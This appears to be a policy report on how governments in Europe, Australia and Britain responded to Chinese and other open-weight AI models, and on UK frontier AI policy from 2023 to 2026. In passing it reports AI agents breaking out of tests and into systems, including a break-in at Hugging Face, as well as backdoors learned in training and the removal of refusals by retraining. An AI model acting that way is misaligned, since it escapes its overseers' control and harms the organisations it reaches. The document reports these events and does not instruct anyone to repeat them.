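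The jailbreak figures also matter less for misuse than they appear to, because a determined attacker can retrain an open American model to comply as well. OpenAI brought gpt-oss's refusal rate close to zero this way.

The reply is least convincing on hidden behaviour. Christakis reports that the security firm Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 weights, but did find altered copies from other people that could run malicious code. This is reassuring about the files DeepSeek published, but much less so about a backdoor learned in training, which ordinary tests can miss. When testing cannot settle the matter, a user has to rely on how far they trust the developer, and can fairly consider the laws that bind the developer. A model's origin is therefore a good reason to test it harder and give it fewer permissions, but it does not reliably indicate how well the model resists attack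 or how much it would help a criminal.

### The British answer

Britain is on neither NÚKIB's list nor Christakis and Raj's list of device bans. A parliamentary question in December 2025 was about the effect that the growing availability of open-source Chinese AI would have on the country. The reply by Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, does not mention China (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

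Narayan said open release encourages innovation, competition and transparency, but warned that "Open model releases may allow malicious actors to remove safeguards" and retrain models for harm. He advised consumers and businesses to consider "whether they trust the organisation hosting the model" and how it handles sensitive questions. He referred them to National Cyber Security Centre guidance and noted that AISI tests open and closed models wherever they come from.

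The advice to judge the host is sound for data privacy, because DeepSeek's weights on a British company's servers pose a different risk from DeepSeek's own app. A blanket ban on anything named DeepSeek would cover both. But the advice does not help with slanted answers or easily hijacked agents, because those faults come with the weights. Advice to users also cannot prevent deliberate misuse by the users themselves. The only safeguard against such misuse in the answer is AISI's testing, and AISI cannot stop anyone from publishing a model. Narayan stated the concern about capability more plainly than the Italian or Czech documents did, but he announced no restriction to address it.

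### Why origin-based measures came first

Governments could restrict AI models based on their country of origin using powers they already had. The Italian regulator issued its order two days after its first question. Australia's Home Affairs secretary, who can issue binding security directions to federal bodies, used that power against TikTok in 2023 and against the Russian security company Kaspersky less than three weeks after the DeepSeek direction. The Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, had already issued warnings about Huawei and TikTok. Governments had no comparable routine for dangerous models, regardless of origin. In Britain, the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade listed the lack of any power to halt deployment among the gaps in the law.

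A government can also tell its own staff what to install, but acting against DeepSeek itself was much harder. When Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, both declined to remove it, according to Christakis. Christakis and Raj report that DeepSeek's worldwide downloads rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release, though its share of Western markets stayed low. A company that can do without European users has little reason to comply with a European rule about what it may publish.

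Device bans also caused governments little disruption. An official who loses DeepSeek can use another chatbot, and ChinaTechNews found no public evidence that US federal agencies had been using DeepSeek before the October order. A capability-based limit would take away capable, low-priced models that many of these governments want. According to Tom's Hardware, a million output tokens cost $0.87 from DeepSeek's V4-Pro and $50 from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. After the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, an analyst told Fortune (2026) that governments would explore alternatives, including capable Chinese open models. Christakis and Raj warn that even origin-based measures have a strategic drawback, because keeping DeepSeek out may deepen Europe's dependence on American AI.

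Evidence about data flows was also easier to gather, because an analyst can watch an app's network traffic and see where the data go. Showing that a model gives criminals meaningful help takes specialist tests and an agreed threshold. For R1, the results would probably have been reassuring, at least in hacking, given its score of 16.7%. The governments that acted in early 2025 did not miss an obvious chance to stop a dangerous model. Lack of evidence has since become a weaker explanation. By the autumn of 2026, researchers had used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on Firefox, and the governments in the table had still not restricted any open model for what it could do. Their lack of legal power over foreign developers and their own wish to use the models explain more of that inaction than a lack of evidence does.

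Enforcement is another obstacle. In February 2025, Capital Brief's *Australia’s DeepSeek ban ‘challenging to enforce’ due to open source code* pointed out that people can freely download, modify and run the model. A ban based on a model's origin still helps if some officials ignore it, because each one who complies reduces the amount of data going to China. But a limit on publishing models above a certain capability fails once a single copy is published, because everyone can then get the model.

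## How frontier security lost weight in UK policy, 2023 to 2025

In February 2024 the British government raised the possibility of restricting open AI models based on their capabilities, regardless of who made them. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its response to a public consultation, listed "Should certain capabilities trigger controls on open release?" among the questions it planned to work through. In January 2025 a new government adopted a 50-point AI plan that did not take up the question. By the end of that year, the government still had not introduced its promised law on the most powerful models. The AI Security Institute continued to test open models, so headlines about Britain dropping AI safety were only partly right.

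### A recent priority

Frontier security had only recently become central to British AI policy. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce to build up the country's AI capability and encourage people to adopt safe models. By September ministers had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk. In November it became the AI Safety Institute, while the taskforce's work on AI in public services stayed in the technology department. Ministers also disbanded two advisory boards with broader remits that year. This chronology comes from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). Any comparison starting in November 2023 therefore starts at a peak in the policy focus on frontier security.

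That month Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental, from the most capable models. The declaration named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns and gave frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety testing. It did not mention open release or model weights. The signatories included China, France and the United States, all home to developers of open models, so a text that needed every signatory's agreement was unlikely to criticise those developers.

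Before the summit, ministers had asked seven frontier AI companies to publish their safety policies, and all seven did. The government also published a guide to good practice for such companies, whose nine areas included securing model weights and preventing and monitoring misuse. A company that publishes its weights can't keep them secure and loses most of its ability to prevent and monitor misuse, so it would have had trouble following the whole guide. The government did not draw that conclusion when it summarised the guide three months later.

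Researchers outside government were more direct. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that some future models might be too dangerous to open-source, at least at first, and looked for other ways to achieve open-source developers' goals. Many of its authors worked at British institutions, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the universities of Oxford and Cambridge. Richard Moulange, now at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, was a co-author.

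### What the Lords committee asked for

The Lords committee published its report on 2 February 2024, after taking evidence from 41 expert witnesses. It concluded that the government's attention was "shifting too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, had told the committee that ministers had "pivoted" into a "tunnel of safety and security risks" and were neglecting skills, industry adoption and help for disrupted sectors.

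The committee's argument was partly about safety. Witnesses said that people learn to test advanced models largely by building them, so a country without a strong AI industry would struggle to keep its experts or influence international standards. The committee also feared that Britain would come to depend on a few foreign companies. Not everyone accepted its diagnosis. The government's chief scientific adviser, Dame Angela McLean, said the work had stayed balanced even though the rhetoric had changed. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, thought the national security problems were urgent and had to come first.

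The committee still found a "credible security risk" from the uncontrollable spread of highly capable open models. It thought banning them entirely would be disproportionate and probably ineffective, and instead asked the institute to find ways to track models after release, standardise their documentation, and review how far it was safe to publish the code, weights and training data of some types of model. It also wanted compulsory safety tests for high-risk models, because it thought relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms was naive.

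The committee judged disasters causing a thousand or more British deaths unlikely within three years, but would not rule them out as open models spread and the next generation arrived. Viscount Camrose, the minister responsible for AI, held a similar view of open release. He said that if open models could be frozen as they were, "we would be very much in favour of it", but he worried about what later models would let malicious people do.

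### From a question about controls to a plan for growth

The government's response on regulation appeared the same month and remains the most detailed official discussion of open release from these years. In it, the government said openness had been good overall for innovation, transparency and accountability. It also said a consensus was emerging on exploring tests and risk assessments for the most powerful systems before deployment, including those developers might release openly. The results could affect how a developer released the model.

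Any future rules would apply only to the few developers of the most powerful general-purpose systems. The government suggested identifying those systems by the computing power used in training and by their scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, with thresholds that could change as the technology developed. Ministers would legislate only if voluntary measures and existing powers were inadequate, and if they were confident that new rules would reduce risk without unduly dampening innovation.

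The Centre for Long-Term Resilience welcomed the case for legislation but warned that the government's approach risked unnecessary delay. Accounts of what ministers intended in the following months differ somewhat. BetaNews' opinion piece *A practical solution to the AI challenge* (2024) welcomed the prime minister's statement that he "would not be legislating" on AI. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025) describes widespread rumours late in the Conservatives' term that they were planning a law on frontier models after all.

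Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It made a similar commitment in that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's programme for Parliament (Rough 2026, *AI safety*, House of Commons Library briefing). These promises were firmer than anything the Conservatives had offered.

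The new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, also commissioned Matt Clifford, chair of the government's research funding agency ARIA, to write a plan for the AI economy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) came out on 13 January 2025, and the government published its reply the same day. The table compares the main texts on the two subjects most relevant here.

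| Text | Severe misuse | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Cyber and biotechnology; possible catastrophe | Not mentioned |
| Response on AI regulation, February 2024 | A possible subject of future rules | Beneficial overall; asks whether some capabilities should trigger controls |
| King's Speech, July 2024 | Not spelled out | Not mentioned |
| AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | Government must protect people from the most significant risks | Encourages open-source software in government |
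| Government's reply to the plan, January 2025 | "Critical risks" from the next generation of models | Promises open-source code in government |
| Kyle's letter and statement on AISI, February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, crime | AISI will test open and closed models |

Most people would not look for biosecurity policy in a growth plan, so the fairest comparison is between passages with the same purpose. In February 2024 the government said the institute would consider open-source systems as well as those with restricted access. A year later, Kyle said in a written statement carried by Parallel Parliament (2025) that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The institute's remit over open models had not shrunk, but the discussion of whether to limit their publication had disappeared.

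### The promised bill

The plan left open the possibility of a frontier AI law. Clifford wrote that it was essential to clarify quickly how the government would regulate frontier models. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025), ministers agreed to consult on legislation and said they intended to make the institute a statutory body (one established by an act of Parliament). They gave spring 2025 as the date. Four days later, SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) reported that the government had also promised MPs a consultation "shortly".

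No bill followed that year, and Rough found the government had still not introduced one by October 2026. The stated purpose of legislation had already begun to change. The manifesto proposed binding rules to make sure companies built powerful models safely. The January reply gave regulatory certainty "to help kickstart growth" as the first aim, followed by protection from critical risks.

The delay mattered for open release because a consultation on the bill was the natural place to decide which models the rules would cover and whether a dangerous one could be published. Without it, there was no obvious forum for settling the question from February 2024. Even with a consultation, the bill might never have included controls on open release. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, urged ministers in November 2024 to avoid AI laws that "limit open source AI development", according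 to Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI*.

One possible reason for the delay is that AISI depends on companies' goodwill for early access to closed models. Clifford advised that a top priority of any frontier regulation should be to preserve the "capability, trust and collaboration" the institute had built. Companies that resented a new law could have given AISI less access, though ministers did not give this as a reason for the delay.

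### Growth, Washington and the companies

The growth agenda has the best documentary support as a cause of the change in emphasis. Clifford's plan opened by suggesting that AI could be the government's "single biggest lever" for delivering its five missions, the first of which was growth. It judged the risks of investing and preparing too little to be "much greater than the risks from the opposite". Keir Starmer, the prime minister, endorsed the plan in a foreword about hospitals, schools and potholes. But the change of government cannot be the whole explanation, because Labour had just promised tougher rules than the previous government. Labour wanted both growth and tougher rules, but only the growth plan had a delivery timetable that the government largely controlled.

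American policy became harder for Britain to ignore after President Trump took office on 20 January 2025. TechCrunch read a speech by Vice President JD Vance at the AI summit in Paris in February as a sign that the US safety institute might be dismantled. Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, saying it lacked "practical clarity". Three days after the summit, Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* took these moves as a hint that Britain would follow the United States in pursuing innovation with little regulation.

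The timing suggests American influence but does not prove it. Kyle explained the change in terms of national security and growth, though a British minister would be unlikely to say publicly that he was acting to please Washington. American policy also cannot explain the first six months of the bill's delay, which came before Trump's inauguration, but it is a more plausible reason why the delay continued.

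Companies lobbied in opposite directions. Microsoft and Google, which both sold access to closed models, told the Lords committee that powerful open models posed security risks serious enough to require more guardrails. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned against letting large AI companies form a "government-protected cartel" on the basis of speculative risks. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which publishes open image models, asked for "open innovation and competition" to become an explicit policy objective. The committee recommended making competition an explicit policy objective, but added that this should not mean favouring open models over closed ones.

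This shows that companies on both sides had a hearing, but not that either persuaded ministers to drop the bill. Alongside the institute's new name, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic, whose models are closed. *Capability, control and growth*, which Meta commissioned from Public First, complains that Britain has no dedicated funding for open-source AI, does not treat it as a strategic priority and still concentrates on "adoption and safety". Meta had an interest in a gloomy assessment, because the report also recommends a £100 million fund and a tax credit. Still, the complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that enthusiasm for open models had pushed security aside.

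The government's own open-source programmes covered code and software tools, not the weights of frontier models, so they explain less of frontier security's decline in UK policy than their name suggests. Clifford recommended sharing code across the public sector and supporting open-source tools that other organisations could adopt. Ministers agreed, and promised to publish the code of one or two AI tools that officials were already piloting. AISI had made its platform for testing models open source in 2024. These programmes may have made "open source" sound like settled government policy, and so made controls on open release more awkward to propose, but the documents contain no direct evidence of that.

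### What the new name changed

Several observers saw the renaming as a retreat. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) described a significant change in approach. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, saw a pivot from "safety" to "national security", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. Computing reported that the renamed institute would drop its work on bias and free speech and concentrate on cybersecurity and crime.

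That was a loss for people worried about discrimination by AI systems, but not for people worried about hackers and biological weapons. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. According to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, Hogarth insisted that the focus "from the start has been on security". He had an obvious reason to stress continuity, but he had argued for putting national security first when the Lords questioned him in 2023. In his statement to Parliament, Kyle also kept the Bletchley theme of losing control of AI, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves".

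The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a new criminal misuse team at the institute, which would work with the Home Office. One of the crimes Kyle had in mind was the production of child sexual abuse material, for which people are already most clearly misusing open models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, had warned in 2023 that offenders could download legal software and make the images offline, with no chance of detection. The renamed institute was better placed to study this harm from open release than the old one had been.

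The institute's funding does not suggest a retreat either. In late 2023 the government planned to spend about £400 million on it to the end of the decade, including £100 million in its first two financial years. The figure cited in 2026 was £360 million. The two sums may cover different years or costs, so the difference is not evidence of a cut.

### Commitments that lapsed and work that continued

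| Commitment or request | Date | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Consider controls on open release | February 2024 | No controls |
| Compulsory tests for high-risk models (Lords committee) | February 2024 | Testing still voluntary |
| Binding rules for the most powerful models | July 2024 | No bill |
| Statutory footing for the institute | January 2025 | No bill |
| Review whether publishing weights is safe (Lords committee) | February 2024 | AISI research and advice to developers |
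| Test open models as well as closed ones | February 2024 and February 2025 | Continuing |

The legal commitments lapsed, but most of the technical work continued. In August 2025 AISI published its advice on managing the risks of open-weight models and its experiments on filtering training data. This was close to the review the Lords committee had requested, but it was addressed to developers rather than ministers. Ministers also continued to talk about the danger, as Narayan's answer to Parliament that December showed.

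Parliament did little to press the point in the meantime. In May 2024, Stowell wrote to the technology secretary about the government's reply to her committee and named copyright and competition as the subjects on which the committee wanted more action, according to the UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*. Without follow-up, a department can easily leave a request to review the publication of weights with its experts.

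It is harder to judge how much the lack of a law weakened Britain's security. The Royal Academy of Engineering had warned the Lords about models hosted overseas, and a British law would not have stopped DeepSeek from releasing R1 in the same month as the Action Plan. But it could have bound developers working in Britain and given ministers agreed thresholds to take to other governments. In its 2024 response, the government had foreseen that voluntary arrangements would become much harder to run as more firms learned to build highly capable systems. DeepSeek was not among the seven companies that had published their safety policies before Bletchley.

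## How security advice returned to UK policy in 2026

The British government entered 2026 without the frontier AI law it had promised, and its AI Security Institute (AISI) still had access to closed models before release only because companies allowed it. By the end of November, the prime minister was publicly warning that AI might advance beyond human control. The advice behind his warning was mostly about closed models inside American laboratories, so it gives weaker support to the case against publishing model weights than readers of the headlines might assume.

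### The fear of losing American models

In June, a US order on foreign access led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, described "a major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States, who urged their governments to act. At the time, Andy Burnham, the former mayor of Manchester, was about to become prime minister. He was not ignoring AI, but Manthorpe found that he and his team did not see it as a priority in itself.

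The suspension made open weights look safer in one respect. A council running a downloaded model that month was unaffected, while one that had built a service on Fable 5 had to find a replacement. In July the Commons science committee warned against reliance on allies. These events help explain why a government might hesitate to restrict open models, which no foreign government can switch off, but they do not show that publishing a powerful model is safe.

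Other events that year strengthened the case for rules. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* reports that the chancellor told banks to prepare for a major security event after Anthropic's Mythos model uncovered thousands of new security flaws. It argues that Labour's 2024 promise of binding rules was based on capabilities that were hypothetical then but had since become real. Ministers still trusted voluntary testing. In a Commons exchange that Westminster Brief recorded in May, a minister praised AISI as one of the only labs in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Mythos.

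After Burnham took office, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report in the Commons, and Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. AISI relies on an American company's goodwill for access, which puts it in much the same position as the customers who lost Fable 5.

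### Questions from Parliament

MPs began to raise the weakness of voluntary arrangements in September. On the 4th, Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, whom Burnham had promoted to attend cabinet as minister for AI. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents prompted her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, how confident the government was in developers' tests, and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or ministers were considering statutory requirements.

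Onwurah also complained about who advises the government. Matt Clifford, who wrote the AI growth plan of January 2025, had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to keep chairing ARIA, the public research funding agency. She called this a clear conflict of interest. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would probably gain from limits on open ones, so her complaint matters for any future advice on open release. She did not accuse Clifford of having slanted any advice.

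The Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) told AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, in a letter on 7 September that it had asked for a meeting in July and had received no confirmation until that week.

A week later, a committee of MPs and peers found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) that the government had focused on AI's benefits for growth, while taking important steps on some risks, "especially around national security". The committee itself was concerned about discrimination, privacy and redress. It objected that no single body co-ordinates AI regulation and that developers are too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. A hospital that runs a downloaded model is an extreme case of the liability problem, because it may have no agreement with the developer beyond a licence that disclaims responsibility.

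Breese (2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*) reported on 8 October that the government was presenting itself as a global leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later, in a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan (2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*) called frontier AI a question of national security and "democratic power", and promised greater safeguards. Woollacott (2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*) asked whether the pledges went far enough.

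### The business committee's ten gaps

The business committee opened its inquiry on 13 October, the day of the MI5 chief's annual speech. According to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), MPs first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. They then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before questioning AISI and senior officials. No Chinese developer appeared on any of the three panels.

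The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed its report, *Guardrails for growth*, four weeks later and published it on 18 November. Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour MPs, so the report was not an opposition attack on the Labour government. Like Clifford's plan, it opens with the economic benefits. AI could raise British productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year, worth up to £38 billion in additional annual output. Clifford had judged underinvestment to be the greater danger. The committee argued instead that people will not take up AI they do not trust, and that agents breaking out of tests and into government systems had damaged that trust. Presenting safety as a condition of growth gave ministers a way to return to safety without abandoning their economic plan.

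The committee praised AISI's research but pointed out that voluntary co-operation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or learn of an incident, or that anyone will act when the institute disagrees with a company about safety. Five of the ten gaps the committee identified relate most directly to open weights. The right-hand column below is an inference from each gap's wording.

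| Gap | What filling it could mean for an open-weight release |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | A standard for deciding that a model is too dangerous to publish |
| No statutory powers of access to models | AISI could test the weights before publication, whatever the developer wanted |
| No safety evidence before release | The developer would have to show its test results first |
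| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Ministers could block a release, but only before the first download |
| Insufficient safeguards for irreversible release | Extra conditions on a step that nobody can undo |

The committee was right to treat irreversible release separately from the power to halt deployment, since an order to halt does not affect copies people have already downloaded. Elsewhere in the report, the committee warns of "different uncontrolled harms" from open weights. It also expects the low cost of Chinese open-weight models to speed their adoption worldwide, which could embed systems developed abroad in the British economy.

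These passages are a warning and a request for protection, well short of a call to ban open release. The "stronger safeguards" in the committee's heading could mean a compulsory retraining test, a period of staged access or a refusal of permission for the most dangerous models. A retraining test would barely burden a well-funded developer, while a refusal would end the release. Ministers need to define acceptable harm first, because until they do, neither a developer nor AISI can tell which models need the safeguards.

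The committee doubted that any single approach would be enough and suggested that Britain may need five at once: targeted legislation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. A duty to prevent harm would burden open-weight developers most, because they can do little about a model after publishing it. Criminal penalties would apply equally to users of open and closed models, but would do little to deter a hacker in a country that does not extradite suspects.

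Governments normally answer a committee's report within two months, which gives ministers until about the middle of January 2027.

### AISI's letter of 29 November

Eleven days after the committee published, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the AI Security Institute's directors, wrote to Burnham. They told him AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They stressed how unsure they were, but thought that if nothing changed, AI might improve too quickly for people to supervise and restrain it.

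Much of their evidence came from the companies. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), OpenAI reported that its average researcher now directed almost six eight-hour days of AI agents' work each working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Agents completed nearly half of the multi-hour research tasks without human help. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The non-profit METR estimated from internal data that models were improving about twice as fast as before. Companies have commercial reasons to advertise such figures, and a share of research "led" by AI is hard to define, but the figures all point in the same direction.

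*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the directors as telling Burnham that there is "no reliable evidence" that current techniques can ensure the safety of more capable systems. They also wrote that no known method makes a model consistently act as its developers intend.

The passages that Burnham read out, and those that Faisal and ai-monitor reported, are about what happens inside a few companies before anyone outside has the model. A rule on publishing weights would not affect that stage, because if OpenAI's agents design a dangerous successor on OpenAI's own computers, the danger begins while the weights are still private.

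The letter matters indirectly. AISI had found in July that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. Suppose closed models were two years from some dangerous skill at the old pace, but now improve twice as fast. They would reach it in one year, and open models five months behind would reach it after 17 months instead of 29. The lag may grow, however, because open developers would also need to speed up to keep it at five months. They may be unable to if the acceleration comes from large numbers of agents that only the richest companies can afford to run.

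### Burnham's four guardrails

Burnham used the letter the next day before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the MPs who chair the other Commons committees. Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, asked how he would protect the country from AI-enabled attacks and from systems advancing faster than anyone could make them safe. Burnham credited Rishi Sunak with founding AISI and said some people in the AI companies had themselves asked for intervention. Byrne published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

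Burnham proposed four principles as the basis for an international agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) calls them guardrails. First, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Second, developers should disclose the risks they know of and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and Burnham told the MPs that these experts might work inside the laboratories. Fourth, the public should be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and "kept out of the hands of bad actors".

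The written statement, including its four principles, does not mention open weights. The principles would still be difficult for open-weight developers to follow if governments took them literally. Moonshot AI, for example, could meet much of what Burnham asks on openness and verification by publishing its test results and admitting auditors before a release. But it cannot intervene when a downloaded copy goes wrong, and it would learn of an incident only if somebody reported it.

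The last principle comes closest to addressing release. Burnham told the committee that developers should "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors" and not make them available to bad ones. Unrestricted open release fails that test because anyone can download the model. But closed models also fail it if hackers can get help from them through clever prompting, and a company could satisfy it just by checking its customers' identities, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do for their strongest hacking models. Burnham presented the principle as something for developers to focus on and announced no rule requiring it, so his remark does not show that he opposes open-weight models.

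His choice of people to consult suggests the same. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sir Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday before the hearing, and planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI. All three run companies that keep the weights of their best models private. The statement mentions no conversation with DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai.

A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) the week before had made the subject more urgent. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it, although investigators were still at work. He also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no underlying numbers, however, and victims may have become quicker to suspect AI. He also did not say whether the attackers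 had used open or closed models, which is the most important information for deciding on a release rule.

### Attention and money without a release rule

Security had regained ministers' attention. Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, a few months after Manthorpe had found that AI was not a priority for him. He also ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The Budget had added £500 million to the £200 million from the last Spending Review. The new money is to pay for tests of frontier models, for cyber defences that use AI, and for better protection of councils, hospitals and schools. The Prime Minister's Office did not break the £500 million down by purpose, so AISI's share is unknown.

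Burnham also wants the G20 group of major economies, whose presidency Britain takes over in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the handover at the G20 meeting in Miami, and will offer its expertise to other countries. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can lead but needs the United States and China on board. For open weights, China's agreement matters most because its companies publish most of the strongest models. It may also be harder to get than American agreement if the compact ever includes limits on publishing them.

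The law had not moved nearly as far by early December.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Limit on publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI bill | Labour promised binding rules in 2024; no bill introduced | None |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet law; the government promises to pass it | None among the duties the government describes |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Due on 9 December | None announced |
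| Manchester Compact | An aim for 2027 | Undecided |
| *Guardrails for growth* | Awaiting the government's reply | Asks for stronger safeguards |

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the only one of these that was close to becoming law, though it is not an AI law. Parliament carried it over from the previous session. It would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Organisations covered by the bill would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would face heavier fines if they break the rules. The bill does not yet cover government services, but after the DWP attack ministers promised an amendment committing them to review whether it should.

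These measures make potential victims harder to attack, whichever kind of model the attacker uses, but the bill places no new duties on companies that publish model weights. It follows the approach of the Five Eyes agencies, which asked organisations to strengthen their defences without seeking to restrict the supply of models. The action plan seems likely to do the same, because the Prime Minister's Office described it in advance as an upgrade to the country's cyber defences.

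A law on the models themselves looked less likely after Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that it could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He spoke after a week of warnings from the prime minister and MI6, the foreign intelligence service, so the warnings had not yet persuaded the minister whose department shares responsibility for AI.

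Reynolds's fear is reasonable for closed models. An American company that disliked a British rule could keep its latest model out of Britain, and the country had just experienced a loss of access in June. The argument is much weaker against a rule that covers only open weights. A Chinese developer that has put a model on the internet cannot withhold it from Britain alone, so British users would lose access only if the rule also forbade them to download it. However, the developer could ignore the rule.

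## Safety institutes and security advisers in other middle powers

In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had not been able to test the model and had only discussed it with the developers, according to *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026). Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI's work, Reuters reported.

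Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 without asking its developer, Moonshot AI, so the institutes of other middle powers could examine it as freely as Britain's could. But the work they published together in 2026 covered how to measure AI systems, not when it is safe to release them openly.

| State | Body | Seat in the international network | Joint work or events in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
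| France | INESIA | Yes | Paper on priorities; statement with Germany |
| Germany | DE-AISI | Only through the EU | Statements with Britain and France |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Yes | Paper on what evaluators should disclose |
| Japan | Japanese AI Safety Institute | Yes | Network's shared guide |
| South Korea | Korean AI Safety Institute | Yes | Seoul safety forum; network's shared guide |
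| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Yes | Memorandum with Britain |
| India | Indian AI Safety Institute | No | None through the network |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Yes | Paper on testing whole systems |

These institutes do more than joint work. The lack of attention to open release in that work does not show that an institute has ignored the subject elsewhere, much less that its experts disagree with their government.

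### France

France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, INESIA, is a partnership without a legal identity of its own. It joins four existing organisations with expertise in cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026). One of them is ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency that advises organisations on running models safely. This arrangement meant France did not have to recruit a whole new staff, but INESIA would presumably need its members' agreement before taking a position on something as contentious as open release.

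INESIA wrote a paper for the network on what evaluators should do first when they are short of time, computing power, access or experts. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the paper recommends that evaluators first work out which decision a test will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step. They should then start with light tests and go deeper only if those reveal something.

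This advice could lead a small institute away from the tests that matter most for misuse. Once Moonshot AI has published a model's weights, no French test result can affect the release. The institute can still help a ministry decide whether to use the model by testing whether an attacker can hijack it. To tell hospitals how quickly they must install fixes, it would have to test how well the model can hack after an attacker has retrained it. The ministry is an obvious user of the first test, but the thousands of organisations that would benefit from the second have not asked for it.

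The French government has strong reasons to favor open weights. Mistral, the country's best-known AI company, publishes many of its models, and the armed forces run Mistral's models on their own premises. But the armed forces could keep their copies if France limited the release of far more dangerous models. AISI's account of INESIA's paper does not mention open weights, and reading that omission as approval of French policy or dissent from it would be guesswork.

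### Germany

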